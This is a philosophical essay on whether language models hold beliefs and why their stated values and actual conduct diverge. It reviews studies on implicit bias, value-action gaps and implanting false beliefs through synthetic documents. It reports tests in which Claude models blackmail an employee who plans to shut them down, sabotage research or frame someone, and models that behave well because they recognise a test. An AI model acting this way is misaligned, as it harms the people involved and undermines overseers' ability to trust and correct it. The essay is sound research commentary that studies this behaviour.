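Sincerity is harder to transfer to a model, because to apply Rey's definition of insincerity, we would already have to know what the model wants others to believe and what it knows. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something and believing that the hearer may know it. We can accept that Juliet is sincere and then ask what she believes, but with a model we can at most check that nobody has instructed it to pretend, and that its answer stays the same when a different one would serve its goals better.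 The "reasoning" text that many models generate before answering doesn't avoid the problem, because training shaped that text too.

Training also shapes what models output about themselves. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the AI company Anthropic bases its post-training on a "constitution" describing the character and values that its model Claude should have. If Claude then outputs "I value honesty", the sentence may be true, but training could have produced it without making Claude behave honestly.

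An accurate self-report doesn't show that a model has special access to its own states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that early studies of self-knowledge in models measured only accuracy, so they could not distinguish direct access from inference. A later answer also doesn't show what a model believed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to research that uses a simple follow-up question to find out what a model believed when it first answered. The same difficulty arises with Gertler's Lucy, who may have started to doubt her marriage only when someone asked about it.

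### Why agreement among answers counts for less

If Juliet gives the same answer in ten conversations over several years, she probably has a settled opinion. Ten matching answers from a model are weaker evidence of a settled opinion, because the same training may have produced them all. When developers reward one egalitarian answer, they make similar answers to similar questions more likely. Within a conversation, the model also generates each answer from text that includes its earlier ones, which makes later answers more likely to match.

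A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model that treats the races as equal in all its work would answer "yes" 99 per cent of the time, and a model that has only learned to give the right answer would do so 95 per cent of the time. If the answers are otherwise independent, ten "yes" answers are (0.99 / 0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.5, times as likely from the first model as from the second. For a person, the main alternative to a settled view might be that she has none and says "yes" 60 per cent of the time. If a person with a settled view would say "yes" 99 per cent of the time, ten "yes" answers are (0.99 / 0.60)¹⁰, or about 150, times as likely from someone with a settled view as from someone without one.

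We could learn more from testing the model's marking than from all ten of its answers. If the first kind of model would pass the test 90 per cent of the time and the second kind 30 per cent, a single pass would favour the first kind by 3 to 1. Models differ from people in degree here, since Juliet's colleagues also reward egalitarian opinions.

### Can a model believe anything?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend the view that models have beliefs on interpretationist grounds. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman predict a model's behaviour in a conversation by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt sets. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) add in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a model can invent a name for something and keep using it to refer to that thing. This is hard to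 explain if models only pass on meanings from human texts, as a photocopier does.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike early ones, are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. It also concedes that a sceptic could accept this result and still deny that models have beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but a belief must also guide action, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes output statements it does not believe.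 The second reply treats inconsistent answers as evidence of lying, but without independent evidence of the goal, it could explain away any inconsistency.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the marking system has not avowed anything, but it might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who recites French sentences phonetically. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when she says them, but she certainly has beliefs.

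Another objection, from *Are language models rational?* (2024), is that not every representation is a belief, because a belief is defective if it is false. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world correctly helps with prediction, for example when the text is a physics textbook. But predicting what mistaken people write requires representing their mistakes, so researchers who find a claim represented inside a model still have to show that the model treats it as true.

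The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a person has a belief only if she can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. This seems to rule out belief in models whose weights no longer change. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do adjust to information within a conversation. On Helton's view, a model might then have occurrent beliefs, in its activations, but no dispositional beliefs, in its weights. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also places occurrent attitudes in activations and dispositional attitudes in weights, but counts both as attitudes.

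Chalmers also tries to avoid the dispute about minds. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the corresponding belief, and he leaves open whether the belief is real. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon objects that the term therefore leaves the important question unanswered. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes a little further and accepts everyday talk of models' beliefs as a defeasible reason to attribute beliefs to them, but urges more caution about consciousness.

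### Who would the believer be?

Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate for the believer, the trained network, because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently with different users. A particular piece of hardware is no better, because one chip may process many conversations at once, and servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive steps of the same one. Most philosophers who have written on the question therefore prefer something closer to a single conversation.

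In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers identifies the believer, or quasi-believer, with a thread of conversation that is held together by memory and continues even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new mind. In their example, Claude is writing a line of verse that will end in "rabbit", and an internal representation of that word guides it from the start. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would receive only the text so far, and might end the line with "habit".

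The believer might instead be a character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which pretraining teaches a model a range of characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines the "Assistant", which has its own goals, beliefs and values. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognisable dispositional profile that we can interpret as a character. A mind could then be a persona within one conversation, or the mechanisms behind that persona wherever it appears. They consider both options serious alternatives to identifying the mind with a single conversation.

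The marking system may or may not be a mismatch case, depending on which of these candidates is the believer.

| What happens | Trained network | One conversation | Persona within one conversation | Persona across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant gives the egalitarian answer in one conversation and biased marks in another | Mismatch | No mismatch | No mismatch | Mismatch |
| The Assistant does both in the same conversation | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
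| The Assistant gives the egalitarian answer, then the same conversation drifts to another persona, which gives biased marks | Mismatch | Mismatch | No mismatch | No mismatch |

The table counts only actual outputs, and dispositions complicate its first row. Even if nobody asks about race in the marking conversation, the model might give the egalitarian answer there too if someone did. That conversation would then have a mismatch of its own, just as Juliet has one even while she mows the lawn. Researchers can test this more directly than they could with Juliet, by copying the conversation just before the model gives a mark, asking about race in one copy and letting the other continue.

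The third row is also open to dispute. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people would say he was still the same person. A new persona also has access to what the model represented earlier in the conversation, much as Gage kept his memories. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real objection to counting the new persona as a new mind.

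Murray Shanahan's role-play view makes it less urgent to identify who or what holds the belief. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) recommends treating a simple chatbot as playing the part of someone with beliefs. *Fictionalism about Personas* holds that the personas are fictional characters that the model generates. On either view, the marking system's inconsistency is like a flaw in a novel whose generous hero behaves meanly for no reason, although the marks go to real students. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) clarifies that he does not deny belief to all such systems. He ties the word "belief" to behaviour and thinks it becomes more appropriate as systems gain ways to consult the world and act on it.

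Congdon thinks role-play undermines even quasi-belief, because a prompt to play a villain immediately reverses what the model seems to believe. But Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona from a superficial role. A model that plays Voldemort while keeping its helpful Assistant persona still refuses harmful requests, so what it says in the role is not an avowal, just as an actor's lines are not.

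### What in-between belief requires

Schwitzgebel's account is the easiest of the three for a model to satisfy, because the model needs only part of a belief's dispositional profile. How much of the profile a model can have depends on whether it includes conscious experiences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls dispositional theories that include them "wide" and those that don't "narrow". Schwitzgebel's is wide, and he holds that something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between believer. A model without consciousness would then be in between about everything, even that Paris is the capital of France, so calling the marking system in between would not distinguish it from a system that answered and marked with perfect consistency.

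In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a model believes* a claim if it

- consistently outputs the claim when someone asks about it,
- often outputs it when it is relevant to something else,
- rarely outputs denials of it or professions of ignorance,
- commonly draws the conclusions that follow from it when they matter, and
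- keeps these dispositions unless it receives new evidence.

The marking system does well when asked directly whether the races are equal but badly when it should apply that claim to an essay, so it is in between believing* and not believing* the claim. Schwitzgebel thought the models of early 2025 were too erratic to have many beliefs*, but he made an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and expected rapid change.

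The account still needs a lower limit on what counts as in-between belief. A doll that plays a recording of "all races are equal" has one disposition from the profile, but nobody would call it an in-between believer. The account also needs excuses suited to models. An instruction to imitate a prejudiced Victorian examiner would excuse biased marks, and so might a fault that kept the marking guidelines from reaching the model. Bias in ordinary marking, with no such instruction or fault, would be evidence that the model lacks the belief.

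### What two conflicting beliefs require

A model has inconsistent beliefs only if it has two conflicting states that each function as a belief, so two conflicting outputs are not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for such a state, each of which a model can meet to different degrees. The representation should be generally accurate about things the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a claim and its negation as true. It should be uniform, so that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. And the model should use it to produce its outputs.

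These standards fit awkwardly with the two-belief account. If one representation of truth covers both of the marking system's supposed beliefs, the conflict between them makes that representation less coherent. If the system uses one representation for answering questions and another for marking, neither is uniform across the whole system. A single conflict might matter little, since the standards can be met to different degrees. A defender of fragmentation could also apply the standards separately to each body of information, but would then need evidence of where one ends and the other begins.

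Research that Beckmann and Butlin discuss suggests that what a model represents as true can depend on the active persona. A network could then represent a claim as true under one persona and false under another. If the network is the believer, it may hold two inconsistent beliefs, but if the personas are the believers, each may hold only one of the two.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project of "thought logging" to record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A log that showed the marking system believing in equality as it answered and believing the opposite as it marked would strongly support the two-belief account. But the log would have to identify attitudes as well as topics. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active does not show whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log would also have to distinguish believing that lenders often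 refuse loans to a certain group from having that as a goal.

Researchers could also check how the supposed racist belief combines with goals. If the system marks down a black student's essay because of this belief, it should also predict that the student will be an easier quiz opponent. A mere tendency to attach low numbers to certain names would not produce that prediction. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that methods that look only inside a model are too fragile to establish beliefs, and that attributions should rest on behaviour.

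### What behaviour and self-deception require

Researchers can easily test a model's behaviour by running it thousands of times on essays that differ only in the name, but behaviour reveals a belief only in combination with a goal. On Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes and which resembles Hunter's, a believer tends to do what would get her what she wants if her beliefs were true. If the marking system's goal is to judge essays accurately, its marks suggest that it believes black students write worse essays. If its goal is to predict the marks human examiners would give, the same marks suggest that it believes examiners are biased. That belief is compatible with its answer about equality, so there would be no mismatch between its words and its behaviour.

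This alternative is more plausible for a model than for Juliet, since pretraining consists of predicting what people write. The university could ask the model for two marks, one that the essay deserves and one that a typical examiner would give. If the bias appeared only in the second mark, there would be little reason to attribute a racist belief to the model. If it appeared in both, Hunter could say that the model has a racist belief, even if the model also described the bias accurately and rejected it.

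On Rey's explanation, a self-deceived speaker must also know better and have a motive for not admitting it. The system's answer about racial equality is a poor candidate for self-deception because it reflects better information than the marks do. The claim "I mark everyone by the same standard" would be a better candidate if the system output it in a conversation that contains all its marks.

To know better, the system must have access to the truth. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) treats a truth as available to a model if it is in the training data or the conversation. This standard is too weak for self-deception, just as owning an encyclopaedia doesn't mean someone knows everything in it. It would be much stronger evidence if the system found the bias at once when told that the same marks were another examiner's, but still denied it in its own case.

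The motive is harder to establish. If developers rewarded outputs that describe the model as fair, that would explain the denial, but the motive would be the developers'. To have its own motive, the model would need a present goal, such as keeping the user's approval, that also affected its other outputs. A model with that goal should deny the bias less often when admitting it would win more approval. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false. The study inferred a hidden aim from a pattern in models' errors, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that errors can be systematic without one. Researchers therefore need evidence of the goal that is independent of the errors.

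Access and a motive would not be enough to distinguish self-deception from lying. If the system noted the bias in its reasoning text but denied it in its answer, it would seem more like a liar. A self-deceived person denies the bias in her private thoughts too, so the reasoning text would also have to contain the denial. The best sign of self-deception might then be the avoidance Bach describes. An agent checking its own work might open every relevant file except the one that lists its marks by race, yet readily open the equivalent file when checking someone else's marks. On Mele's account, the agent would not even need to know what the file contained, as long as one of its own goals biased the search and led it to a false conclusion.

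## Experiments comparing what models say with what they do

The essay-marking system is imaginary, but researchers have tested real models for similar gaps between what the models say and what they do. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

### Unbiased answers and biased associations

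The closest real parallel to Juliet comes from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, later published in PNAS (2025). They turned the Implicit Association Test into a test of word association. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which the model receives two names, such as John and Sara, and has to associate them with words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most models that passed explicit tests of bias still made racist and sexist associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same pattern in every model tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

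A stereotyped association is weak evidence of a stereotyped belief. People who have to assign "kitchen" to either John or Sara may choose Sara because they know the stereotype, even if they don't accept it. The time pressure in the human test is meant to prevent such choices, but the matching task almost encourages them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that much simpler programs, which only track which words occur together in ordinary text, also show humanlike associations. Few philosophers would say that these programs believe anything about women. Bai and colleagues also looked for biased decisions, which are closer to Juliet's grading.

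When a user prompted ChatGPT to reconsider its associations, it immediately pointed out that they were biased. We would expect a self-deceived speaker to resist admitting this. But asking whether an answer could be wrong hints that it is, so ChatGPT's reply doesn't show that it had already registered the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* also reports that reasoning before answering reduces such bias in some cases. In those cases the model is more like Ben, who only needs a reminder, than Juliet, who can't reason her first impressions away.

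### Personality questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models behave as their answers to personality questionnaires suggest. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one questionnaire about traits such as agreeableness and another about self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some cards carried a penalty. In a test of sycophancy, they answered moral dilemmas, then were given the same dilemmas again with a user's opposing opinion added. Other tasks measured biased associations and whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

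Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that psychologists would expect in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Qwen3 235B, the largest model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the only model clearly above chance, with 82 per cent of the links in the expected direction.

The researchers also instructed the models to be agreeable and checked which measurements changed. In their statistical analysis, the coefficient was about 4 for self-reported agreeableness and, depending on the wording of the instruction, between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. The models described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users about as often as before.

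Juliet's behaviour conflicts with a particular proposition she asserts, but a model that describes itself as considerate can stick to its view of a dilemma without contradicting itself. Han and colleagues' design may also understate the link between self-reports and behaviour, because each model's questionnaire answers varied only with the background prompt, a randomness setting, and chance. This is a little like checking whether Juliet grades more fairly on days when she rates herself as slightly fairer. Still, anyone choosing a model for a job would learn little from its questionnaire answers. The study did not test reasoning models, so it leaves open whether those do better.

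### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, about 56 values such as equality, loyalty and social power. They set each value in 132 scenarios, one for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, for a total of 7,392 value-scenario pairs. For each pair, a model rated its agreement with the value. Separately, it chose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one going against it.

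The models' "alignment rates", on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, although the stated value and the chosen behaviour conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of the pairs. The rates are low partly because they are F1 scores, which here ignore every pair where the model both agreed with the value and chose accordingly. If a model agrees both times in 79 of 100 pairs, disagrees both times in 2 and is inconsistent in 19, it is consistent 81 per cent of the time, but its F1 score is (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 19), or about 0.17.

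Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected social power as a value but chose the behaviour of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. A manager can do all this without caring about power. For some models, most of the conflicts ran in one direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,421 conflicts, and in 1,385 of them it disagreed with a value and then chose the behaviour that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse in 903 of its 1,106 conflicts. A general preference for one type of option might explain this better than dozens of hidden values.

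In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles models endorsed with the choices they made in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, put each to the models in ten wordings, and then presented specific cases. A model that endorsed a principle in all ten wordings but followed it in only six cases out of ten would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

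However, some of the questions don't match their cases. One question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the paired case, the model plays Peter and says which of two women he likes, but a generalisation about people doesn't settle what Peter should answer. Another question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the cases saving the five would mean hitting two other people.

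A better-matched question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the cases that follow, the model chooses "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. If it answers yes to the question but keeps choosing "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer, it isn't following the principle it stated.

Gu and colleagues also found that a small change of format often reversed a model's choice. Researchers therefore need to check whether a model's words and choices disagree more often than its answers to two wordings of the same question. Suppose a model contradicts itself 12 per cent of the time when researchers rephrase a question, and its words and choices conflict 15 per cent of the time. Sensitivity to wording would then explain most of the conflict. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over eight wordings of each task.

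Models tend to stay consistent with what they said earlier in a conversation, so Gu and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for each prompt. This prevents the first answer from influencing the second, but it also means that any conflict is between answers from different conversations. Whether such a conflict counts as a mismatch depends on who or what the believer is.

Words and choices agreed better in Tagliabue and Dung's *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025). The researchers asked models about their preferences, then let the models move around a virtual environment and choose between alternatives. The stated preferences generally correlated well with the choices. In a second experiment, changes to the set-up altered the models' responses, though not at random. Tagliabue and Dung hope to measure the welfare of AI systems, if these have any, and a preference that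 appears in both words and choices is better evidence for that purpose than one that appears only in words. But training could produce the same preference in both without anything being good or bad for the model.

### Implanting a belief

Another approach is to try to give a model a belief and then see what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others contradicted basic science.

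The researchers compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, chosen from 20 that Claude had written. The second, mechanistic editing, alters selected weights to replace one association with another, for example so that the model links baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. The third, synthetic document finetuning, starts from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A model uses this description to generate articles, academic papers and textbook passages that support the claim. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it would not bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

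These tests of behaviour resemble a check of a dispositional profile. The examples in the first three rows of the table concern the claim about cakes.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result after training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Usually relied on the false claim, except for the most implausible claims |
| Consequences | Answer a question about safety in bakery kitchens | Often answered as though the claim were true |
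| Estimates | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run | Often gave an estimate that fitted the claim |
| Warning | Answer from first principles after a warning that its recent training was false | Kept to the claim almost as often as without the warning |
| Critique | Find what was false in a passage that supported the claim | Usually missed the false claim, unless it was very implausible |
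| Debate | Answer another model's objections over four turns | Usually kept to the claim, and often argued back |

Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompting did well on the first three tests, but the prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. Someone who saw only the oven code might therefore have thought a prompt worked as well as training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen prompting by training models to treat claims in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still gave up the claims when someone pushed back over several turns.

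More reasoning made little difference to the beliefs implanted by documents. Slocum and colleagues tested this on six of the claims, using the reasoning model Qwen3 32B. In one case, the model noted that the common advice was to bake cakes at 350°F, considered both that and 450°F, and still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief. But Gendler and Helton expect beliefs to respond to evidence, and a model that keeps defending the 450°F claim after being given good objections does badly by that standard. Resistance doesn't rule out belief, since the students in the suicide-note experiment were stubborn too, but too much of it would make the model's state look less like a belief and more like a fixed habit.

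The researchers also trained a "truth probe", a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones on other subjects. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, though not for the most implausible claims.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used 20 other claims for comparison. This time they trained probes specifically to pick out the false claims. The probes detected most of them, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff.

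The fact that probes can detect an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording. A person might also remember where she learned something without doubting it.

### Two laws of gravity

One of the implanted claims, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, produced a real mismatch. Doubling the distance between two bodies divides the gravitational force between them by 4 under Newton's inverse square law, but would divide it by 8 under an inverse cube law. After training, the model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the cube law, it correctly identified the law as false.

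Schwitzgebel could say that the model is in between believing the cube law and not believing it. The model is disposed to calculate with the law and draw conclusions from it, but not to accept it in a critique. This fits well with Slocum and colleagues' idea that beliefs vary in depth.

On the two-belief account, training added a belief in the cube law without removing the older belief in the square law. A physics problem activates one belief, and a request for criticism activates the other. The model would then be like Jack, who could say where Beatrice Ogden lived but not who lived in her apartment.

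Someone who infers belief from behaviour would conclude from the physics problems that the model believes the cube law. But Rey's explanation would need to change, because the model's explicit verdict is better informed than its behaviour. The cube law therefore looks more like what Rey calls an ossified belief, such as the superstition of people who knock on wood, than like the churchgoer's self-deception.

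A simpler explanation is that the model may just have picked the least plausible sentence, since a request to find what is false in a text implies that something is. Researchers could test this by making the same request about a text that states the square law. If the model rejected that law too, its critique would be poor evidence of any belief about gravity.

If the model accepted the square law, researchers could then ask it many related questions in both settings, about orbits, tides and weight at high altitude. The two-belief account would gain support if the model always used the cube law in problems and the square law in critiques. If it mixed the two laws unpredictably within each setting, there would be little reason to say it had two organised beliefs, and "in between" would be a better description. Researchers could also check whether a truth probe classified the cube law as true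 while the model solved problems and as false while it criticised texts.

Giving the model a goal would help assess the behaviour-first account. For example, it could be asked to steer a simulated spacecraft and told that only reaching the target counts. If it switches to the square law, it was probably going along with the cube law in the physics problems, as I might go along with your description of the man with the gold tooth. If it keeps using the cube law and misses, there is a much stronger case that it believes the cube law.

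### Training a model in what to profess

Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated factual claims and caution that values may be different. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how training on values affects conduct. They used fictional tests in which a model working on its own has a chance to do something wrong. In one, an employee who is about to shut the model down is having an affair, and the model could use this for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

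Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

The researchers then trained the model only to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. But the quality of the advice mattered, and the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

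Training on the advice examples, which contained only conversation, changed what the model did when it could act for itself. So training a model in what to say can change what it does, at least when the training includes reasons. Han and colleagues' instruction to be agreeable had almost no effect on behaviour, but it was a sentence in a prompt and gave no reasons. Juliet has good reasons and years of practice at stating them, yet her grading is still biased. One difference is that training adjusts the same weights the model uses when it acts, whereas Juliet's arguments may leave the habits behind her grading unchanged.

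Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test, though they could have learned to recite it without following it.

The change was incomplete. The models' answers differed depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, even in Claude Opus 4.5. Moran distinguishes attributing a belief to oneself on the evidence from avowing it, and a model can similarly describe Claude's values correctly without giving them as its own. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its better conduct depended partly on the Claude persona.

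Other evidence suggests that such training often changes behaviour only in a limited range of situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the ideals it sets out. These statements are compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training carried over much better than the rest.

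### When a model recognises a test

A low rate of misbehaviour is harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests but had recognised that they were tests. If Juliet graded fairly whenever a colleague was watching, we would learn little from those grades about how she graded during the rest of the term. They would show that she could grade fairly, and perhaps that she cared about seeming fair.

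Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail scenario became public, so the models could not have read about it. The models could still have noticed that the story was contrived. The researchers suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction. In that case, blackmail would be weak evidence of what the model would do in a real company, just as good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

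A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether the model has recognised a test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can instead look for a representation of being tested in the model's activations, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model then misbehaved, they would know that its earlier good conduct had depended on recognising the test.
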